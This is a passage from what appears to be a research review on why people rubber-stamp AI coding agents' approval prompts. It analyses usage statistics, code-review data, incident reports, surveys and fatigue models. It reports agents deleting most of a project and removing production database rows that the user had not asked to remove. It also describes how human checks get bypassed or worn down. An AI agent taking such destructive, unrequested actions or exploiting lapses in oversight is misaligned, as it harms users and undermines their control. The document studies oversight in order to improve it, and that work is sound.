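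Experiments by Jenkins and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues varied memory load, but their participants judged browser permissions and phishing emails, not agents' actions. No published experiment appears to have varied the difficulty of a separate primary task while people responded to an agent's approval prompts. The best evidence that interference leads people to approve harmful agent actions is therefore indirect.

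| Study | Agent approval prompts | Separate primary task | Load varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Yan | Yes | No | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Offloading Score* | No | No | Time limit only |

The missing experiment could repeat Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command per person, but randomly give half the people an easy second task and half a demanding one. If 13.6% of people caught the command with the easy task and half that percentage caught it with the demanding one, a study with about 310 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's sample was larger than both groups combined.

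A catch rate near 14% can't fall much, though, so a prompt with a higher catch rate would make the test more sensitive. If people caught 76% of harmful commands with the easy task and 60% with the demanding one, about 130 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Each session should also include a few legitimate commands that look unusual, so researchers can calculate d′ as well as the catch rate.

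## Usage records, incident reports and interviews

In ordinary use, people answer prompts about their own files, often with other work to do. Few experiments reproduce either condition. But nobody plants harmful commands in ordinary use, so a company can count how often people approved but doesn't know how often they should have refused.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Claude Code users accepted 93% of manual prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account of March 2026, and 97% according to its announcement in August. In the announcement, Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through reflexively, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, the approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful and careless users can both approve about 97% of prompts. For example, if 2 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user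 who approves 97% of prompts, including those two, would still approve 96.8% after starting to refuse them.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is therefore also weak evidence about safety. Refusals fell from 70 prompts in 1,000 to 30. If 2 in 1,000 were dangerous throughout, at least 38 of the 40 refusals that disappeared were of legitimate actions. Perhaps the agent improved, the users who refused most moved to automatic review, or Anthropic changed how it counted.

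An approval rate is more informative when harmful requests are common. If 10% of requests were harmful, a user who refused 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. The actual share is probably much lower. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and that includes actions people wanted, such as emailing a customer. Approval prompts concentrate on riskier actions, so harmful requests may be more common among them. But if the share is near 0.8%, a user who refuses 3% of requests could be catching all the harmful ones or none of them.

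### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If someone objects to 3% of individual steps, and each objection is independent of the others, the chance that they reject a plan with 16 steps is

1 − 0.97^16 = 39%

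In practice, one misunderstanding tends to make several steps wrong at once, so the plan would need more than 16 steps to reach 39%. Still, the gap could arise even if people check each step of a plan no more carefully than a single command.

Timing may also matter. A plan usually arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a command may arrive after they have turned to something else. This can't explain the whole gap, because many single actions also come quickly. According to Anthropic's usage records, Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The memory-for-goals equation predicts that someone who concentrated on their instruction for 3 seconds would recall it about 74% of the time after 45 seconds on other work, and 4% of the time after 10 minutes. Forgetting should therefore matter mainly in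 the longest runs.

Plans are also easier to judge than commands because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, for example, doesn't show which folder it would delete.

Perhaps the most important difference is that people reject plans to improve them. Sending a plan back with comments is a normal way to work with an agent, and it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user can object to a plan for any of the first three reasons without having noticed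 anything dangerous.

Neither 39% nor 3% is a catch rate. To test whether people check plans better than single prompts, researchers could put the same unauthorised step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others. They would need to keep the wording the same and show both at the same point in the task.

### Users who stop the prompts

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw, and many users had reduced how many they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule could be 48% or about 24%.

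The company also reports that 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts users who silenced the prompt for a project's test command together with users who bypassed every prompt.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The approval rate leaves out users in those sessions, which can lower the rate and make users seem more careful. Suppose 25 of 100 users approve everything unread and the other 75 refuse 4% of their prompts. If they all get the same number of prompts, the approval rate is 97%. When the 25 start bypassing prompts, the rate drops to 96%, although nobody is checking more carefully.

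Interference could contribute to the choice to bypass prompts. A developer who expects to lose their place in an email several times a day has a good reason to turn prompts off, much as the NIST employees planned their work around logins. The interruptions would then have reduced oversight even if the developer had answered every prompt carefully.

A sandbox removes prompts with less risk. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic did not report whether its employees judged the remaining prompts better, and their approval rate wouldn't show whether they had. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts and a sandbox removes 840 of the others, the approval rate falls from 97% to 81% even if users read no more carefully than before.

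Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and led the company to build the sandbox. Its evidence is the 93% approval rate, which can't show that users' attention declined. To show that it did, Anthropic would need to compare how well the same users judged actions known to be harmful early on and later.

### From approving to watching

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, rather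 than giving up on oversight.

That is plausible, but some of the difference may exist because the experienced users were heavy users who preferred automatic approval from the start. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with safety. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of interruptions, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

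Watching is also a poor defence against an action that takes a fraction of a second, because the folder may be gone by the time the developer notices the deletion. An approval prompt holds the action until a busy developer responds, whereas without one the agent carries on unless someone tells it to stop.

If users are moving from approving to watching, dual-task models may become more relevant. Someone who writes an email while following an agent's work has to divide attention continuously, so these models fit that situation better than they fit a prompt that waits for an answer.

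Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and automatic review. It had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

These are shares of flagged sessions, however, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with automatic review 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval, serious harm would be equally common under both arrangements. Users also chose which arrangement to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. Broad allow-rules stay active under manual approval, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval, as people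 use it, is safer, but we can't tell from it how many harmful actions people saw and approved.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Code review provides a longer record of how individuals judge agents' work. Coding agents submit proposed changes, called pull requests, to public software projects, where people review them before accepting them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers become more lenient. They analysed 11,429 reviews from a seven-month period by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents.

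The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time:

| | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the other reviews, reviewers commented without approving the code or formally requesting changes. The 42.4% approval rate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers refused the rest, and it isn't comparable with the 97% for Claude Code's prompts.

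Comparing the ten groups may exaggerate the trend if frequent reviewers, who may be more lenient anyway, supplied most of the later reviews. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews avoids most of this problem. The approval rate then rises less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, but the increase is still much too large to be due to chance. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

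Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments fell by 22% while approvals rose. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before.

People have less to comment on when they approve, which weakens that argument. Suppose approving reviews contain no comments and other reviews average 1.4. The overall average would then fall from 1.01 comments per review at an approval rate of 27.9% to 0.81 at 42.4%, which is almost the whole observed drop. If approving reviews contain half as many comments as other reviews, the higher approval rate still explains about 40% of the drop. Better code from the agents could therefore have raised approvals and reduced comments, even if reviewers inspected it as carefully as before.

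The researchers didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the year. They compared agents' code with code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for agents' had risen to 41.7%. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but they could have approved more of the agents' code either because they had stopped checking it or because it had improved.

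Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which seems to weaken the explanation that the agents were steadily improving. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, too few to separate the effects of experience and date reliably. Reviewers may also have learned how to get better code out of the agents.

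Records of what happened to the code after approval would be better evidence. If reviewers had learned from experience that they could trust the agents, the changes they approved later should need no more repairs than earlier ones. If they had stopped checking the changes, they should approve more faulty code over time, unless the agents improved enough to hide the effect.

Interruption is unlikely to be the cause. Code review is scheduled work, so reviewers can finish what they are doing first, and the median time before they submitted a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. They may have had a growing backlog, but the review was their primary task when they did it. If their checking did get worse, people can become careless about an agent's work even without a second task to distract them.

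Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be chance. One likely reason is that code reviewers can see the changed lines, while someone answering a prompt has to work out what a command will do. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful about some dangerous actions, including destructive commands, so the two habits aren't completely unrelated.

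### Reports of damaged files

Most public complaints about agents damaging files don't describe a user ignoring a clear warning. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers traced each report to the model, the software around it, the user's review, or some combination.

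In 105 reports (36%), the user's review contributed to the incident. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These counts add up to 111, so at least 6 reports involved both.

Neither group can be used to estimate how often people fail to read prompts, because in the 80 reports the user had given up the chance to refuse, and in the 31 reading more carefully might not have helped. One prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Another showed a long chain of shell commands for replacing one word in a file, and included an option to turn off prompts for that kind of edit.

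The researchers had no category for users who got a clear prompt and approved it without reading it, the mistake that habituation would most directly cause. Such cases probably exist, but they would be hard to find in complaints. Someone whose agent has deleted a folder has little reason to say publicly that they approved the deletion without reading the prompt, and may not remember doing so.

To estimate how much protection prompts provide, we would need to know how many sessions ended without damage, both with prompts and with prompts bypassed. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, but these similar percentages don't show that prompts prevent almost nothing. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and some describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. People also write about dramatic losses more readily than small ones,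 and can't report losses they never noticed.

The reports are more useful for showing how users end up without protection. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning the protection off was reasonable for the first task, but it stayed off for later ones. A study of individual approvals alone would miss this mistake.

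Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed their actual effects. It still interrupts the user about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. For most other changes, the user does one review at the end instead of guessing in the middle of a task. The user could choose when to do the review and would see which folder the agent had deleted. This should reduce interference and supply missing information, though people could still approve the final list without reading it.

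### Developers' accounts of their own checking

Interviews can reveal reasons that usage records leave out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
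| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |

Time pressure was one reason for not checking. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." They tested the result and shipped it when it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. These accounts suggest that people check less when they are in a hurry, but they would have the same reason to hurry if the agent's work were their only task.

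Familiarity was another reason users paid less attention to prompts. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. The interviewee may have become habituated or sensibly concluded that such requests were harmless, and may not know which. But another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Some people gave up because there was too much to review. One said there was no way to go through every request, and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. The respondents who skipped the agent's reasoning cited time, fatigue and too much information. Adding more explanation to each prompt could therefore make the problem worse unless the important part is easy to find.

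The most common answer in the table was to check some requests more carefully than others. That works for a command that openly deletes files, but not for `python3 setup.py`, because the command doesn't show what the script will do.

Self-reports are good evidence of what people believe they do and how they explain it. They are also the easiest way to learn about choices that leave no record, such as deciding to skim. Salerno and colleagues point out that when a third of respondents admit they have become less careful, the true share is probably higher. But people can't report what share of harmful actions they catch, because they don't know about the ones they missed.

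Even respondents' descriptions of their own attention can conflict. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Some may have meant that they concentrate on risky requests, while others may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Reading a request carefully also doesn't guarantee a good decision.

The wording of a question can greatly change the result. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. None of these percentages measures mistakes, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible.

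Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions without close review, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The finding is at least a reason to doubt that general warnings about risk will fix the problem.

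Wu and colleagues also provide a little evidence about interference. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, as were those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), each accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. They also concern approval of code, not actions, and it isn't clear which way the influence runs, since someone who doesn't understand the code may find every interruption more demanding.

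Companies could get better evidence from their own records, with users' permission. When a prompt appears, the software could record whether the agent's window is in front and how long ago the user last typed in it. This would help to separate people who were watching the agent from those who had turned to other work, though it wouldn't show what else they were doing. If a company also added an occasional harmless test request, it could compare how often each group caught these requests.

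## Simulations and formal models that forecast when checking fails

A company with good usage records would still need a model to forecast from them how many harmful actions its users will catch. Several recent models address part of this problem, such as how a reviewer tires or how often an agent should ask for confirmation, but none includes the work that a prompt interrupts.

### Reviewers with a limited capacity

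Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a coding agent with a guard, a program that either lets each action run or sends it to a person for approval. The more actions the guard sends, the more tired the person gets. After ℓ reviews, the chance that they stop a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *C* is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, they stop every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, and then their catch rate falls by 2 percentage points per review. After 50 reviews, *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so they miss half. After 65, the catch rate reaches 20% and stays there.

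Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, 83 of them labelled dangerous. Sending every action to the person was never the safest policy:

| Capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the person reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard skips one early review, every later action moves forward one place in the queue, which raises the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points at each of the 40 places where reliability is falling. If the person would have reached all 40, these gains add up to 0.8. Skipping the review therefore helps if the skipped action's chance of being dangerous is less than 0.8 times the average for the later actions. The guard only has to pick out actions that are somewhat safer than average, even if dangerous actions are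 rare.

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed curve. If reliability never fell, each skipped review would be a missed chance to catch a problem, so it would be safest to send 100% for review. Turan chose the slope, the floor and the capacities without fitting them to real decisions, and proposes studying real reviewers next. If people do tire this way, attackers could also exploit the volume of prompts.

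The labels are another problem, because for 52 of the 83 dangerous actions they mean only that the agent should ask first. The set's ambiguous cases include installing a package and deploying to a staging server, which developers often want. A rested developer might approve these too, but the simulation counts only a tired reviewer's approvals as misses. Opinions about risk also differ. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one considered 45 of the 125 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

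The formula's most important omission for predicting rubber-stamping is the primary task. It counts only reviews, so after 50 prompts it gives the same reliability for a developer in the middle of an email and one with nothing else to do.

### Where the fatigue curve comes from

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, a system that divides a stream of images between an AI classifier and a person. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. If *n* is the number of images the person has classified,

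accuracy during warm-up = start + (peak − start) × (*n* / *n*₁)²

accuracy afterwards = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[*k* × (*n* − *n*₂)])

Accuracy peaks at *n*₁ and is halfway through its decline at *n*₂, and *k* sets the steepness of the decline. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, with *k* = 0.1. In a session of 100 images, *n*₁ is 5 and *n*₂ is 37.5, so accuracy after 50 images is 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp[1.25]), or 77%.

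The table compares this example with Turan's curve and with the equation that Vance and colleagues fitted to decisions about phone permissions. Of the three, only the equation from Vance and colleagues is based on real approvals and refusals.

| Decisions already made | Turan, capacity 25 | FALCON example | Phone permissions, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 25 | 100% | 93% | 80% |
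| 50 | 50% | 77% | 67% |
| 65 | 20% | 72% | 58% |

After 65 decisions, the forecasts range from 20% to 72%. The FALCON figures also measure accuracy, not the catch rate, and a user who approves everything is almost always accurate when harmful requests are rare.

FALCON outperformed competing systems in tests with simulated people who tired in the way it assumed. When the simulated people stayed accurate throughout, dividing the work did no better than giving it all to the person or all to the AI. For a comparison with real people, Zhang and colleagues used a published study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That 12-point fall is smaller than the 20- to 40-point drop from peak to floor they had assumed for the matching set of medical images.

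Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for declines in accuracy among 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 pictures. Only 18 people (0.7%) lost more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second. Their accuracy didn't follow a common curve. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then collapsed, while another briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and recovered completely.

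The quality of approvals could still decline more than this, because a developer can approve every prompt and nearly always be right. Someone labelling a picture has to choose among ten categories, so they have no such default answer.

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they read as healthy, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This large drop means more false alarms, so the equivalent for approvals would be refusing more legitimate commands, the opposite of rubber-stamping. When the researchers simulated a radiologist from other hospital records, the changes over a week were too small to affect which cases the system should hand over, so they had to multiply the swings within each day by three or six to test their method.

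Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right, rather than assuming a curve. That would suit approvals better because people vary so much, but a company rarely learns whether an approval was right unless it planted the request as a test.

### When an agent should ask for confirmation

*When Should Users Check?*, by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues, treats confirmation as a scheduling problem. In a preliminary study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. They typically confirmed whether the result looked right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work.

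The researchers turned this cycle into an equation for the time a task will take. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. With the same times for every step, the expected time for the rest of the task is

T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + T\*(*m* − 1)]

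The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and T\* is the expected time from a given step onwards if the later checks are in the best places. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total.

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, diagnosing an error takes 3 seconds per step, and the agent needs 10 seconds to redo a step. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks after step 4, the check takes 10 seconds, the diagnosis 6 and the redoing 30. The total is 46 seconds, plus the time to explain the correction. Checking after step 2 would have cut the 46 seconds to 26. But an additional check takes 10 seconds even when the agent has made no mistake, so it saves time overall only if mistakes are common enough. Under the model, the user should check almost every step of a 16-step task if the agent gets 70% of steps right, and only at the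 end if it gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but added 4.5% when the agent went wrong late.

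However, almost four fifths of the measured time was the agent's own work. A user who writes an email during that time loses less by waiting, but each check interrupts the email. Dual-task models could estimate the time needed to resume the email, which the equation omits. If resuming takes 4 seconds, the confirmation time in the equation rises from 10 seconds to 14, and the equation may give longer gaps between checks.

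The model also assumes that users notice errors. Once a user confirms a step, the program treats everything up to it as correct, with no term for an error the user missed. The preliminary study contradicts this assumption, because participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. In the other two, both hotel bookings, it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake.

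This assumption could make the model respond badly to rubber-stamping. The researchers suggest estimating confirmation times from usage logs. If a user starts approving prompts without reading them, the logged times get shorter, so checks appear less burdensome and the model may schedule more of them.

In the main test, people confirmed 38% faster with the schedule than with a single check at the end. This may be a real gain, because they had fewer steps to review each time. But the main results don't include how many wrong steps people confirmed. People also had good reason to check, because six of their seven trials contained an error.

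Finally, the model minimises time and assumes the agent can redo whatever went wrong. That assumption fails when, for example, the agent deletes a folder that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest including losses other than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions.

### Inspecting and recognising

Because none of these models predicts the catch rate from what the user is doing, a forecast has to combine parts of several theories. A simple version is

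catch rate = *i* × *q*

where *i* is the chance that the person inspects a harmful request and *q* is the chance that they then recognise the danger and refuse. This ignores people who refuse a harmful request by luck.

Habituation and the cost-benefit inequality for reading a prompt both concern *i*, and both come from outside dual-task research. Interference mainly affects *q*, because the person keeps less in mind to compare the command with, but it can also lower *i* by making each check take longer.

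A company could record four inputs for such a forecast:

| Input | Factor it helps estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earlier prompts | Inspecting | Careless users may get through more prompts |
| Decision time | Inspecting | People can recognise a familiar command at a glance |
| Task state, such as time since the user last looked at the agent | Both | The software can't tell what the user is trying to remember |
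| Information shown in the prompt | Recognising | People may skip a longer explanation |

The catch rate alone can't separate the two factors, so an estimate of *q* has to come from people who are almost certainly looking.

A browser game provides a rough one. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Over 40,000 plays, Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, found that the average player caught 66.3% of the threats and that 7% approved everything. If the other 93% inspected every command, they recognised about 71% of the threats. For Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, this gives

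*i* = 13.6% / 71% = 19%

The estimate of *i* depends on how hard the commands were to judge. Players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive ones, which would lower the estimate to about 14%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description caught 45% of harmful actions, which would raise it to about 30%. Some players also did well by blocking commands indiscriminately. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players therefore probably recognized fewer than 71% of the threats, and the testers may have inspected more than 19% of the commands.

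Even with this uncertainty, the estimates suggest that the testers missed dangerous commands mostly because they didn't inspect them. If they inspected 19% of the commands, recognising every danger in those commands would raise the catch rate only from 13.6% to 19%, whereas inspecting every command would raise it to 71%.

A recall question would be a better test. Right after someone approves a planted command, the researcher could ask them to pick it out from a list of five similar commands. People who had read the command would usually succeed even if they had missed the danger, while people who hadn't looked would be right about a fifth of the time.

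### Testing the forecast on published numbers

The simplest forecast adds up the measured effects. In the scanner experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people made 7% errors with no memory task, and holding a code in memory added about 15 percentage points. Among Anthropic's testers, the catch rate fell by about 12 points over a session. Together these give

7% + 15% + 12% = 34% missed

The testers actually missed about 95% after 50 or more prompts. They already missed about 83% early in a session, before most of the 12-point decline.

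Adding percentage points is crude, and multiplying the factors instead makes the estimated effect of interference even smaller. In the scanner experiment, holding a code in memory cut correct answers from 93% to 77%. If this drop was entirely a loss of recognition, and all the testers were under the same load, then an early catch rate of 17% would mean they were inspecting 17 / 77 = 22% of the commands. Without the load, they would have caught 0.22 × 93%, or about 20%. Interference would then explain only 3 of the 83 percentage points they missed.

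Calculating in odds attributes more of the misses to interference. The code multiplied the odds of an error by 3.7, and removing an effect of that size would raise the testers' early catch rate from 17% to 43%. If every error in the scanner experiment was an accepted malicious request, and half the requests were malicious, the catch rate would rise to 50%. Testers would still miss at least half of the dangerous commands, and there is no evidence that they were under such a load.

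The comparison with phone permissions points to the starting level. Catch rates fell at about the same pace in log odds in both studies, but the students started at 2.08 and the testers at about −1.59. At the students' rate of decline, closing that gap would take

(2.08 + 1.59) / 0.027 ≈ 136 warnings

The testers therefore started at roughly the level the equation predicts for a student after 136 warnings. They may have brought habits from earlier work with agents, since a developer can answer that many prompts in a few days. The result fits equally well with the testers never having had a reason to look, because unlike the students, they had little at stake and had seen mostly ordinary requests.

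The main thing left unexplained is therefore how likely someone is to inspect the first few prompts. Dual-task theories can't predict this because it is set before any load is added. The cost-benefit inequality predicts the right direction, but it would put the chance at zero for anyone with nothing to lose, and some testers did catch the command. A company would have to measure this starting rate among its own users before it could forecast anything else.

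### A prediction for automatic review

Automatic review changes both the number of prompts and the prevalence of harmful ones, so it can be used to test the combined forecast. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and the user makes the final decision on every action the reviewing model blocks. The model blocks 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic has reported. Out of 100,000 actions, the user sees 89 harmful requests and about 400 harmless ones, so prevalence rises from 0.1% to 18%.

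If reading reveals the harm half the time and a harmful approval loses the user two hours, as in the earlier example, each reading is now worth

0.18 × 0.5 × 7,200 ≈ 650 seconds

Under manual approval, inspecting a prompt was worth 3.6 seconds, less than the 8 seconds it took. At 50 actions a day, the user would also see only about one prompt every four days, which leaves little opportunity to habituate. Both theories predict that people will inspect a much larger share of these prompts.

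Trust in the filter could prevent this. With the same costs, a user should skip reading only if they believe fewer than 1 in 450 prompts is harmful. That belief would be badly wrong, but experience could encourage it. Because 82% of the prompts are false alarms, about 37% of users would see at least five before their first harmful request. Others may assume the model has already dealt with anything serious and that the prompt is a formality.

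Recognition could also get worse. The user has been away from the agent for longer, so they are more likely to have forgotten the instruction, and the harmless requests that remain may look suspicious. If inspection rises from 20% to 60% while recognition falls from 70% to 50%, the chance of catching each harmful prompt still rises from 14% to 30%.

Yan's experiment is weak evidence of this pattern. People who received only the requests left after automatic review spent longer on each than people who saw every request, but approved slightly more of the unauthorised ones. This is consistent with people inspecting harder cases more closely. The experiment doesn't test the main prediction, because harmful requests were already common in both groups.

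A proper test would vary prevalence and trust separately. Researchers could show some people a harmful request among many routine ones and show others the same request among a few suspicious ones. In each group, half the prompts would mention that an automatic reviewer had blocked the action, and the rest would look like ordinary requests. If the forecast is right, people should catch a larger share of harmful requests when they are common. If trust is the problem, mentioning the reviewer should lower the catch rate for the same requests.

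A user who can override every block can let through dangerous commands that the reviewer model caught. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused 137 of those 937. If users had the final say and checked no better than the testers, the combined system would catch 13.0% of all the dangerous commands, slightly fewer than the testers caught alone. For the combined system to do better than manual approval alone, users would have to refuse more than 15.3% of the dangerous commands that the model blocked.

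### Signs that checking is failing

A company needs a way to notice when its forecast is wrong, and waiting for an accident is slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded long before a failure gets through. If a developer reviews 50 prompts a day, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and the developer's catch rate drops to 10%, the first harmful approval comes 22 working days later on average.

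Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose watching the reviewer's behaviour instead. Most of the signs they list also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | The commands have become familiar |
| Reviews don't get longer when the actions get more complex | The prompts explain complex actions better |
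| The user disagrees with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
| The user stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | The prompt already contains what they need |
| The user misses errors planted in the agent's work | The planted errors were unusually hard |

Review times are also easy to measure wrongly. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, reviewers' response time more than tripled while the number of comments fell. They think the code waited longer in a queue and then got a shorter review. A company that looked only at the total time would have concluded that reviewers were being more careful. For approval prompts, timing should start when the user brings the agent's window to the front, not when the agent asks for approval.

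The same researchers found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). This could reflect declining effort, or approvals may simply need fewer comments. Comparing comments only among reviews that ended in approval would help distinguish these explanations.

Planted requests are the most direct measure, and a few can be enough to detect a large change. If one in every 100 prompts is planted, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day sees three planted requests in six working days. Someone who catches 90% of planted requests would miss all three only once in 1,000 times, while someone who catches 10% would miss all three 73% of the time. Telling a 15% catch rate from a 10% one would take hundreds of planted requests, so a company would have to combine results from many users to detect small declines.

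Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees. People may also learn to satisfy the measure. A developer who knows that the company flags fast approvals can wait ten seconds and then approve the command without reading it.
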